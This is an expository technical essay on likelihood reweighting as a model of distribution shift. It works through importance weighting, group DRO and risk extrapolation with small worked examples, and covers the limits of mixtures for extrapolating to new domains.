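# Likelihood reweighting as a model of distribution shift: its limits for extrapolation to new domains, and the alternatives

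## Domains, risk and reweighting: the background

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learns from and the data it is later used on. A model that learned to find tumours on tissue slides from three hospitals may lose accuracy at a fourth, perhaps because it relied on quirks in how the first three stained their slides. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses this case, which comes from a standard benchmark. Predicting or preventing such losses requires a model of shift, which is a description of the new distributions that could occur, given the ones already seen.

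Likelihood reweighting is a common model of distribution shift that represents a new distribution as a weighted sum of the distributions of known sources. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) analysed this model as a repeated game in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. They concluded that it may suit changes in the mix of known subpopulations but might be the wrong model for extrapolation to new domains. Evaluating that conclusion requires a few definitions, most of which are much older than the dispute.

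### Predictors, loss and risk

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the standard account of learning from examples, which has three parts. A source draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A "supervisor" assigns an outcome y to each input according to a conditional distribution that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine has the task of choosing, from the set of functions it can implement, the one that best approximates the supervisor's answers.

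A predictor f is one of those functions: it takes an input and returns a guess at the outcome. A loss ℓ puts a number on how bad a guess is. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))²; for classification it can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this number directly, because the distribution is unknown. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) replaces it with the average loss on the available examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM.

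The case for ERM has two steps. For a predictor fixed in advance, the average loss on n independent examples is an unbiased estimate of the risk, because each example's loss has the risk as its expected value. ERM, however, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the examples, and that average may be low by chance. Vapnik therefore also requires the averages to converge to the true risks uniformly over the whole set of functions. This condition is necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest attainable risk as the data grow. Both steps assume that the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, so neither offers any assurance about performance on a different one.

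A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a country, a camera in a forest or a calendar year, with its own probability distribution over inputs and outcomes. Other authors call it an "environment" or a "group". A predictor has a separate risk on each domain and can do well on one and badly on another. ERM on the pooled data minimizes an average of these risks, weighted by each domain's share of the data, so a hospital that contributed nine-tenths of the slides gets nine-tenths of the weight.

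### Covariate shift and importance weighting

A distribution over inputs and outcomes factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically while the relation between symptoms and disease is the same. Under conditional shift, the distribution of outcomes given the inputs changes, as it would if two hospitals applied different diagnostic criteria to the same symptoms.

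Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the most common mistake in this area is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

Where it is stable, there is a classical correction. The density ratio w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x) is the number of times likelier an input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by this ratio:

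E_train[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_test[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The two sides agree because the left one is an integral of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) p_train(x) p(y | x), in which p_train(x) cancels against the denominator of w(x). This leaves the loss weighted by p_test(x) p(y | x), which is exactly the test distribution under covariate shift. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, and people over 70 make up 10% of the training patients and 40% of the patients at the new hospital, each older training patient gets a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of 2/3. Under conditional shift, p_train(x) still cancels, but the remaining product combines the new hospital's inputs with the old hospital's outcomes given those inputs, so it doesn't describe either hospital.

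The method goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which was written with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. Shimodaira showed that with large samples the density ratio is the best weight when the statistical model is misspecified, meaning that the true relationship is not among the functions it can express. When the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. A straight line can't fit a curve well everywhere, and weighting by the density ratio improves the fit where the test inputs will fall. A model that can express the curve doesn't need this tradeoff, so unequal weights only make it use the data less efficiently.

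Whether reweighting can recover the test risk depends on support, the region of inputs to which a distribution gives positive probability. If some test inputs lie where the training distribution gives no probability, there are no training examples there to weight up. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) define support over pairs of inputs and outcomes. They prove that the weighted training loss equals the test risk whenever the training support covers the test support. When it does not, and the loss function is always positive, the weighted loss is below the test risk for every predictor because it omits the uncovered part of that risk.

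They also illustrate the problem with coloured points spread over four squares. The training data came from only the left two squares, and the test data came from all four. In one version of the task, weighting still gave a good classifier, and in another it failed completely. The result depended on what lay in the unseen squares, which weights on the training points could not account for.

A better algorithm cannot remove this limit. Zhao explains why with two worlds that agree wherever the training distribution puts probability and have opposite outcomes elsewhere. Both worlds produce identical training data, so a learner with only those data must return the same predictor in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Any guarantee outside the training support therefore requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

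Full coverage is not always enough in practice either, because the density ratio can be unbounded. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the test inputs have density −log(x), so the ratio goes to infinity near zero and a few examples there can dominate the average. The ratio is also usually unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it from unlabelled training and test inputs. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe the plain method as unbiased but numerically unstable on small samples. Common remedies reduce this instability by flattening the weights, for instance by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, but they introduce some bias.

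### Old groups in new proportions, or a new group

Two different problems go under the heading of distribution shift across domains, and they share much of their vocabulary. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, write both with a single formula. The training distribution is a mixture, a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one:

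P_train = Σ q_train(d) P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of domain d. The test distribution is the same sum with other weights, q_test(d).

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions differ. For example, CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men, so models that learn to recognize blond hair tend to use gender as a cue and make more errors on a population with more blond men. In a WILDS task that involves classifying land use from satellite images, a model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, although the training data included both. The usual aim in this setting is a low error on the group where the model does worst.

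In domain generalization, the test domains are disjoint from the training domains. The fourth hospital is an example, as is a wildlife camera at a site with no training camera. Some datasets mix the two problems. In the satellite task, for example, the test data come from later years than any of the training data, but from the same regions of the world.

Despite the common notation, the sum in *WILDS* runs over all domains, including those nobody has observed, while likelihood reweighting, as Rosenfeld and colleagues use the term, sums over the known domains only. For the fourth hospital, the test weights in the *WILDS* sum fall entirely on a distribution whose training weight was zero, so the formula is true but gives the learner no information about that distribution. For subpopulation shift, likelihood reweighting is close to a restatement of the problem, though it still requires each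 group's own distribution to stay fixed while the proportions change. *ProME* (2026), on learning without group labels, makes the same assumption. For domain generalization, likelihood reweighting is a substantive hypothesis that a new hospital will look like some recombination of the old ones.

### Reweighting the world and reweighting the training data

"Reweighting" can also mean either a claim about how the distribution will change or a training method. The claim is that the next distribution will be a weighted sum of the known ones. The training method sets how much each example or group counts in the loss, and it can be used whether or not the claim is true. The two are easy to confuse because importance weighting chooses the weights in the loss to match an assumed change in distribution.

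Even when a shift consists only of changed group proportions, knowing the test proportions may not single out one set of training proportions worth using. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a theoretical model of such a shift, with four groups that each always make up a quarter of the test data. They computed the test accuracy for each of 49³ (about 118,000) settings of the training proportions. Balanced training data gave an accuracy of 0.921. The best tenth of settings all reached at least 0.918, and many of them were far from balanced.

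A practitioner may also, as a precaution, give extra weight to the group with the highest loss, as group distributionally robust optimization does, without predicting the group proportions in future data. Results about how well a reweighted training loss performs are thus weak evidence about whether new domains are reweightings of old ones, which is the claim Rosenfeld and colleagues question.

### Three domains on a line

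In a simple example with no inputs, a predictor is a single number β, used as the guess for every case. The loss is squared error, and the outcomes in each domain follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is 0 in domain A, 2 in domain B and 5 in domain C. The learner has unlimited training data from A and B but none from C.

With squared error, the risk is the squared distance from β to the domain's mean, plus the variance:

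R_A(β) = β² + 1

R_B(β) = (β − 2)² + 1

R_C(β) = (β − 5)² + 1

The 1 is noise that no predictor can remove. Some values:

| β | Risk on A | Risk on B | Risk on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 26 | 10 | 1 |

Now take a mixture that puts weight λ on B and 1 − λ on A, with λ between 0 and 1. Risk is an expected value, so the risk on a mixture is the same weighted sum of the separate risks:

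(1 − λ)(β² + 1) + λ((β − 2)² + 1) = (β − 2λ)² + 1 + 4λ(1 − λ)

Only the first term on the right depends on β, and it vanishes at β = 2λ, so the best predictor for the mixture is 2λ, which lies between 0 and 2 whatever the proportions of A and B. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM converges to β = 1. Even at β = 2, the best of these values for C, the risk on C is 10, although a risk of 1 is attainable. More data from A and B would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 2λ more precise.

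The importance weights of the previous pages cannot help here. With no inputs, the whole difference between the domains is conditional shift, which a ratio of input densities cannot correct. One could weight individual outcomes instead. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, so A and B occasionally produce values near 5, and an even mixture of the two could in principle be reweighted to match C. An outcome of exactly 5 would need a weight of about 180. The weights vary so much that, by the usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, about 16,000 observations from the mixture would be equivalent to one from C. Computing the weights would also require the density of C, which is unknown.

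Most people would say that C lies beyond A and B, in the same direction and somewhat further out. Turning that into a definition is harder, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that "interpolation" and "extrapolation" have no agreed meaning in this literature. A definition that allows only mixtures excludes C, while one that allows every distribution faces the problem of Zhao's two indistinguishable worlds. A useful definition of "beyond the training domains" would need to include C and still give a learner some basis for prediction.

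## Interpolation as mixing, extrapolation as negative weights

Interpolation between domains is usually defined formally as mixing. If the training domains have distributions P_1, …, P_m, an interpolation is any mixture P_λ = Σ λ_d P_d. With two domains, these mixtures form a line segment with a domain at each end, and with three they form a filled triangle. Rosenfeld and colleagues took this definition from earlier work on subpopulations. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses "interpolation" in the same sense and contrasts interpolating the shifts present in the training data with extrapolating them.

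A learner who expects some mixture, without knowing which, can prepare for the worst one. This amounts to a game with a single round. The learner chooses a predictor f, and then an adversary who knows f chooses the weights that give it the highest risk. The learner's best choice solves

min_f max_λ R_λ(f)

where R_λ(f) is the risk of f on P_λ. This objective is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Distributionally robust optimization in general minimizes the worst risk over some allowed set, often all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, objected that such a set can include implausible distributions and so produce overly pessimistic models. Mixtures of groups that the analyst has defined from prior knowledge are a much smaller set.

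### The worst mixture is a single domain

The adversary seems to have infinitely many options, but only m of them matter. Because risk is an expected value, the risk on a mixture is the same weighted sum of the separate risks:

R_λ(f) = Σ λ_d R_d(f)

For a fixed predictor this is a weighted average of m numbers. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and the adversary reaches the largest by putting all the weight on that domain. Therefore

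max_λ R_λ(f) = max_d R_d(f)

for every f, and the two sides have the same minimizers. This is Proposition 1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The argument places no condition on the loss or on the type of predictor, beyond finite risks. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove the same equality for per-domain regret, which is convex in the weights instead of linear.

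The effect is visible during training in group DRO, which usually keeps one weight per group and updates the weights alongside the model. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which concerns diagnosis from chest scans, each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.01 × its current loss) and then rescales the weights to add up to one. At that rate, if one group's loss stays 1 above another's, its weight grows a hundredfold relative to the other's after about 460 updates. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses four codebooks as groups, each defining a different set of targets for a speech model to predict. It reports that without a penalty on uneven weights, all the weight went to the codebook with the highest loss. Both papers add such a penalty so that the other groups keep some weight.

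In the example from the previous section, domains A and B have risks β² + 1 and (β − 2)² + 1. Both equal 2 at β = 1, and moving β in either direction raises one of them, so the group DRO solution is β = 1.

The hardest mixture depends on whether the learner sees the weights before choosing its predictor. If it does, its lowest attainable risk with weight λ on B is 1 + 4λ(1 − λ). This is largest at λ = ½, where it equals 2 and the best predictor is again β = 1. *MixMax* (2024) proves more generally that, over the space of bounded functions, the best predictor for some mixture solves the group DRO problem, and that maximizing a concave function of the weights finds this mixture. Group DRO in this setting is thus ERM on suitably rebalanced data. On the line, its answer must be the best predictor for some mixture of A and B, so it lies between 0 and 2 and cannot reach 5, the best predictor for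 C.

### Known groups and fairness

The mixture model is right when future data consist of the old groups in new proportions. Group DRO then gives a guarantee without a forecast of those proportions, because the risk on any mix is at most the risk on the worst group. Suppose 90% of the data come from A. ERM gives β = 0.2, with a risk of 1.04 on A and 4.24 on B. Compared with ERM, group DRO raises the risk on A by 0.96 and lowers the risk on B by 2.24, which is worthwhile if B might become common.

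Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on data with this structure, defining each group by a label and an attribute correlated with it. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land, so a model that relies on the background does badly on that group. In CelebA, where gender is the misleading cue, 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. How much group DRO improves on ERM in trained networks depends heavily on regularization. In one task of the CT study, the groups were the four centres that made the scans, which matched how the organizers scored the entries.

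The guarantee also extends slightly beyond mixtures. Freni and colleagues show that if the inputs have the same distribution in every domain and the noise has constant variance, the guarantee covers any domain whose mean outcome, as a function of the input, is a weighted average of the training domains' mean outcomes. For example, it covers a domain with mean 1 and variance 1. Mixing A and B adds variance, so no mixture of them has this distribution, but the risk on this domain never exceeds the larger of the risks on A and B.

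Group DRO can also serve as a standard of fairness, which requires no prediction about the test distribution. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) advocates minimizing the error of the worst-off group, and *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) connects the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's max-min principle. Proposition 1 is not a drawback for this purpose, because the listed groups are the ones people care about. When there are more than two groups, however, many predictors may tie on the worst group and differ widely on the rest. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore minimizes the second-highest error among the tied predictors, then the third-highest, and so on.

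The maximum in group DRO compares raw risks, so noise in a domain counts as much as avoidable error. If the outcomes in B had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the risk on B would be at least 9 whatever the learner did. Group DRO would then choose β = 2, the best predictor for B, and the data from A would have no influence. Freni and colleagues point out this problem and note that per-domain regret removes it by subtracting each domain's noise. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that outliers cause similar trouble. It also lists current uses of group DRO, including choosing the mix of pretraining data for language models.

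### Letting weights fall below zero

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed a way past the mixtures in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. Their starting assumption is that the differences among training domains show the directions in which distributions vary, and that a test domain may lie further out in the same directions. Going from A to B means adding the difference B − A once. Adding it two and a half times gives

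A + 2.5(B − A) = −1.5A + 2.5B

The weights still add up to one, but one of them is negative. Without a limit on the negative weight, the adversary could make the combined risk arbitrarily large whenever two domains had different risks, so Krueger and colleagues set a lowest permitted weight, written here as −α. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the results bounded affine combinations and use them as their formal model of extrapolation.

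The adversary's best choice again follows from linearity. Write each weight as λ_d = −α + μ_d, where μ_d ≥ 0. The weights λ_d add up to one, so the μ_d add up to 1 + mα, and

Σ λ_d R_d(f) = −α Σ R_d(f) + Σ μ_d R_d(f)

The adversary controls only the last sum, which is largest when the whole amount 1 + mα goes to the domain with the highest risk. This gives Proposition 2 of Rosenfeld and colleagues:

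max_λ Σ λ_d R_d(f) = (1 + mα) max_d R_d(f) − α Σ R_d(f)

The worst domain gets weight 1 + (m − 1)α, and every other domain gets −α. Any of the m domains could be the worst, so the adversary is again choosing from a finite list of m weightings. Geometrically, the allowed set is the segment or triangle of mixtures enlarged by a factor of 1 + mα around the even mixture, and the m weightings are its corners.

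Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that extrapolation should be fundamentally harder than interpolation, and that a one-shot game over m corners does not capture this. The criticism is fair, but having only m corners to check does not make the interpolation and extrapolation objectives alike, and they can select very different predictors.

### From a large α to equal risks

The right-hand side of Proposition 2 is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

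max_d R_d(f) + α Σ (max_e R_e(f) − R_d(f))

The first term is the group DRO objective. The second is α times the sum of the differences between the worst domain's risk and each domain's risk. Krueger and colleagues call the full objective minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), and it reduces to group DRO when α = 0.

If the largest gap between two training risks is ε, the MM-REx penalty is at least αε, so it grows without limit in α for any predictor with unequal risks. The penalty is zero for a predictor with the same risk on every domain. A very large α therefore in effect restricts the choice to such predictors, if any exist, and selects the one with the lowest common risk. Because the penalty falls when risk rises on the low-risk domains as well as when it falls on the high-risk ones, minimizing the MM-REx objective can raise the risk on the domains where the predictor does best.

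The variant that Krueger and colleagues recommend in practice, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

Σ R_d(f) + τ Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ = 0 gives ERM when the domains are equal in size. With two domains, MM-REx penalizes the absolute difference between their risks, and V-REx penalizes the squared difference. The absolute difference has a kink where the risks are equal, so the gradient jumps when the domain with the higher risk changes. The squared difference is smooth there, and V-REx trained more stably in the REx paper's experiments.

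*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses a drawback of this smoothness in a simplified model. It examines how much weight a predictor still gives to a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome only under particular training conditions, as the penalty becomes stronger. When that weight is small, the shortcut's benefit in training is proportional to the weight, while the variance penalty is proportional to its square. The benefit therefore exceeds the penalty close to zero, so V-REx keeps shrinking the shortcut's weight but does not remove it at any finite strength. Group DRO suppressed shortcuts at low strengths, but their weight then levelled off at a nonzero value. Both patterns also appeared in small neural networks trained on synthetic data.

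### The three domains again

On the line, weights of −1.5 on A and 2.5 on B give the combined risk

−1.5(β² + 1) + 2.5((β − 2)² + 1) = (β − 5)² − 14

The combined risk is smallest at β = 5, which is the best predictor for C. A learner who somehow knew these weights would find that predictor without any data from C. But the combined risk at β = 5 is −14, and an average of squared errors cannot be negative, so this is not the risk of any distribution. The true risk on C is (β − 5)² + 1, which is 15 higher than the combined risk at every β.

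The density has the same defect. With φ for the standard normal density, the combined density is

−1.5 φ(y) + 2.5 φ(y − 2)

The ratio φ(y − 2)/φ(y) equals e^(2y − 2), so the total is negative wherever e^(2y − 2) is below 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. That happens for every y below 1 + ½ ln 0.6, or about 0.745. Integrating gives a "probability" of about −0.90 for outcomes below that point and 1.90 for outcomes above it. The mean is 5, as it should be, and the "variance" is −14. A smaller α does not solve the problem. With weights of −0.1 and 1.1 the combined risk is positive everywhere, but the density is still negative below about −0.2. In this example any negative weight, however small, takes the combination outside the set of probability distributions. (Affine combinations of log-densities never produce negative densities, but they are a different model of shift.)

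A mathematical object that is not a distribution might still lead the learner to a good predictor. Here it does not. The MM-REx objective for A and B is

max(R_A(β), R_B(β)) + 4α|β − 1|

because R_A − R_B = 4(β − 1). Both terms are smallest at β = 1, so the one-shot answer is β = 1 for every α. V-REx gives β = 1 at every penalty strength too. ERM on equal amounts of data from A and B gives the same number, and the risk on C remains 17.

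This happens because the allowed set grows in both directions. At α = 1.5 it includes the combination centred on 5, and also a mirror image with weights 2.5 on A and −1.5 on B, which is centred on −3. If the learner moves β from 1 towards C, A becomes the worse domain and the adversary switches to the mirror image. At β = 1.5, the mirror image has a combined risk of 6.25, compared with 2 for every combination at β = 1. The data from A and B don't show whether the next domain lies beyond B or on the other side of A, so a worst-case learner must guard against both and stays at β = 1.

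### When a combination is a real distribution

Negative weights do sometimes produce a genuine distribution. With two domains whose densities are p_A and p_B, −α times p_A plus 1 + α times p_B is non-negative everywhere if and only if

p_A(x, y) / p_B(x, y) ≤ (1 + α)/α

at every point. The density ratio between the domains must have an upper bound, and a smaller bound leaves room for a larger α. For two normal distributions with equal variances and different means the ratio is unbounded, which is why every negative weight failed above.

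Colored MNIST, a test that Krueger and colleagues use, is a favourable case. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from digits 5–9 in images that are red or green. The share of green digits in the class 5–9 is 80% in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Weights of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, so this affine combination is exactly the test domain. The density ratio of the second training domain to the first is at most 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, just under the limit of 8/7. Swapping the two weights would put 160% of green digits in the class 5–9, so the result would not be a distribution.

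This time the adversary also chooses the useful direction. A predictor that relies on colour does worse in the 80% domain, so with α = 7 the positive weight goes there, and the adversary's choice is the real test domain. The accuracies that Krueger and colleagues report show the difference between the objectives:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
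| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Group DRO could not protect against a reversal of the colour cue, because no mixture of 80% and 90% is lower than 80%. Allowing negative weights raised test accuracy by more than 40 points. However, the comparison overstates REx's advantage, since Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of these numbers came from tuning on the test domain. On DomainBed, a benchmark that averages over several choices of test domain, they selected settings using only the training domains. V-REx then scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%, and the two were within a point on three other image datasets. This is not surprising, because the two training domains alone give no reason to expect a test domain that requires α = 7 rather than α = 1 or none at all.

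A single α also controls extrapolation in every direction. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with four training domains that differ in the frequencies of two yes-or-no features. The first feature has a frequency of 0.4 or 0.6, and the second has a frequency of 0.1 or 0.9. With α = ½, the allowed set is three times as wide as the set of mixtures. The first feature's range becomes a plausible 0.2 to 0.8, but the second's becomes −0.7 to 1.7, which includes impossible frequencies. Both ranges widen by the same factor, even though the domains already varied almost as much as possible in the second feature.

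A combination whose density is negative in places can also have the same risk as a real distribution. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, work with a linear causal model in which inputs and outcome depend linearly on one another, and domains differ only in their noise. One reference domain, with distribution P_0, has less noise than the others in every direction. Their objective adds to the reference risk R_0 a multiple γ of the average excess of the other risks:

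R_0 + γ Σ ω_d (R_d − R_0)

The ω_d are nonnegative weights that add up to one. With two equally weighted domains and γ = 5, as in their examples, the objective is −1.5 times the risk on the reference domain plus 2.5 times the risk on the other, the same weights used on the line above. Shen and colleagues prove that minimizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the worst risk over a set of real test distributions, some with much stronger noise than any training domain.

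The proof works because squared error in a linear model depends on the noise only through its second moments, the averages of squares and products. Since the reference domain has the least noise in every direction, a real distribution can have the extrapolated second moments. This condition fails on the line, where A has the lower risk when β is below 1 and B has the lower risk when β is above 1. Neither domain is quieter for every predictor, so the combined risk can be negative. The negative weights in Shen and colleagues' method are therefore meaningful because of the causal model and the assumption about the reference domain.

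### Equal risks as a regularizer

REx can be defended even if some of the combined densities are not real distributions. Krueger and colleagues use bounded negative weights mainly to motivate the method, and the algorithm they recommend penalizes unequal risks. If a predictor has the same risk on all training domains, then by linearity it has that risk on every affine combination of them, including those that are real distributions. On this view, the penalty is a regularizer that favours predictors with equal risks. Its justification would be that such predictors tend to rely on relationships that stay stable when the domain changes.

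Krueger and colleagues prove a version of this for linear causal models. Suppose each training domain either leaves the system undisturbed or fixes one input at a chosen value, and each input is fixed at three different values across the domains. If the predictor gave some input a coefficient other than its true causal effect, the risk would be a quadratic function of the value at which that input was fixed. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the three risks could not all match the risk in the undisturbed domain. A predictor with equal risk in every domain must therefore use the true causal coefficients. The theorem requires that the data include all the causes of the outcome, that the interventions affect only the inputs, and that the noise in the outcome be the same in every domain.

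Much depends on the last requirement, as another example in the same paper shows. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and let X₂ be an effect of Y with strength w. A predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has a squared error that includes the terms

(bw − 1)² σ_Y² + b² σ₂²

where σ_Y² and σ₂² are the noise variances of Y and X₂. If only σ₂² differs between domains, the risks are equal only when b = 0, and the predictor uses the cause alone. If only σ_Y² differs, the risks are equal only when b = 1/w. Minimizing the risk then gives a = 0, so the predictor ignores the cause and relies entirely on the effect. In simulations where the noise in the outcome varied, the squared error of REx's estimated weights on non-causal inputs reached 19.2 in one setting. The error was 0.10 for invariant risk minimization, a rival method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain.

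Even where no causal question arises, equalizing risks can raise some of them without lowering any others. *Minimax Group Fairness* makes this objection to equal error rates as a standard of fairness, because at a minimax solution every group's error is at most the common error of any solution that equalizes them. In the version of the line example where B has variance 9, Group DRO chooses β = 2, with risks of 5 on A and 9 on B. As α rises from 0 to ½, the MM-REx answer moves from β = 2 to β = 3, where both risks have risen to 10, and it stays there for every larger α.

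The move happens to be towards C, and it halves the risk there from 10 to 5. If A were the noisy domain instead, the same procedure would move β from 0 to −1 and raise the risk on C from 26 to 37. The relative noise of A and B determines the direction, regardless of where the next domain lies.

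## What no mixture of the training domains can represent, and how often it matters

A new domain can fall outside the mixtures of the training domains in two ways. It may contain inputs that no training domain contains, or it may relate inputs to outcomes in a way that no average of the training domains reproduces. Both limits follow from the definition of a mixture. Several research groups have studied how much they matter in practice by splitting observed differences between domains into parts with different causes.

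### Inputs that every training domain misses

Let G be a region of inputs, such as all patients over 70. A mixture gives it the probability

P_λ(G) = Σ λ_d P_d(G)

If every training domain gives a set G probability zero, so does every mixture of them, and so does every affine combination with negative weights. A predictor's answers on G therefore don't affect its risk on any of these combinations. ERM, group DRO and REx give the same score to two predictors that agree outside G, even if they give opposite answers throughout G.

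An experiment with US census data shows how much depends on whether the training data include at least some examples from across the target population. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict whether a person has a job, using only people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy on the general population was 66%, about 17 points lower than on the young. No mixture of domains within this training data, such as states or sexes, would contain a 40-year-old. Fitting a model on more data, newly sampled from all ages, raised accuracy to 73%. In a milder version of the experiment, the training data covered all ages but contained too many young people. Accuracy on the general population was then 69%, and reweighting the existing examples raised it to 80%.

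### Relations outside the range

The second limit applies to inputs that the training domains do contain. Dividing the joint density of a mixture by its density over inputs gives

p_λ(y | x) = Σ w_d(x) p_d(y | x), with w_d(x) = λ_d p_d(x) / Σ_e λ_e p_e(x)

The weight w_d(x) is the probability that a case with input x came from domain d. These weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the mixture's distribution of outcomes at x is a weighted average of the domains' distributions at x.

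Suppose the data do not record whether people have a degree, and that in every state, among people with the same recorded characteristics, 80% of those with a degree and 60% of those without have a job. In state A 20% of these people have a degree and in state B 40% do, so the employment rates there are 64% and 68%. Every mixture of A and B gives a rate between those two numbers, so no mixture can represent state C, where 70% have a degree and the rate is 74%. In the example of the three domains on a line, which has no inputs, this limit alone excludes C.

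State C can be written as a combination of A and B if negative weights are allowed. With weights of −1.5 on A and 2.5 on B, the share of people with degrees is −1.5 × 20% + 2.5 × 40% = 70%, and the employment rate is −1.5 × 64% + 2.5 × 68% = 74%. The same weights produced negative densities in the example on the line, but here they give a real distribution because the states differ only in the proportions of two hidden groups.

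Recording degrees would also make the relation between inputs and employment the same in all three states, leaving only covariate shift. Mixtures of whole states still could not produce C's 70% share of graduates, but importance weighting could, since it sets a weight for each individual.

A relation can also lie within the range at every input and still match no mixture. The weights λ_d do not vary with the input, so choosing them to fit one input determines the average at all the others. For example, if A and B have the same distribution of inputs, w_d(x) equals λ_d at every x. A new domain that follows A's relation for men and B's for women then matches no mixture, unless the two relations coincide.

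### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

Cai and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much of a performance drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. For a fixed predictor, let R_P(x) be the expected loss at input x when outcomes follow P, and R_Q(x) the same when they follow Q. A comparison of the two makes sense only at inputs that both distributions contain. The method therefore uses a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

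p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both densities are large and zero where either is zero. The increase in risk from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)], for familiar inputs that are harder on average
2. E_S[R_Q(x) − R_P(x)], for a changed relation at shared inputs
3. E_Q[R_Q(x)] − E_S[R_Q(x)], for inputs that were rare or absent in training

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the sum is exact. Because nobody can sample from S directly, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and weight each example by the estimated probability that it came from the other distribution. These probabilities cannot exceed 1, which avoids the unbounded density ratios that can arise in ordinary importance weighting.

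Their estimates, in percentage points of added error, were:

| Training and test data | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, only ages up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, too many aged up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
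| Satellite images, ERM | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The employment cases check that the method finds shifts whose causes are known. In the first, the researchers removed educational attainment from the inputs because people tend to have more education in Maryland than in West Virginia. The model, trained only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed most of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When the researchers trained a new model on the West Virginia data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Because they built these cases to contain particular shifts, the results are little evidence of how common each kind of shift is.

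The three terms also do not match exactly what reweighting can and cannot fix. The last term combines rare inputs with unseen ones. It was the largest term in both age experiments, yet reweighting was effective in the one where older people were only rare. The middle term can include noise. If outcomes at the same input are less predictable in the test domain, R_Q(x) rises for every predictor, and no method could remove that increase. The decomposition is not valid if the two distributions share no inputs.

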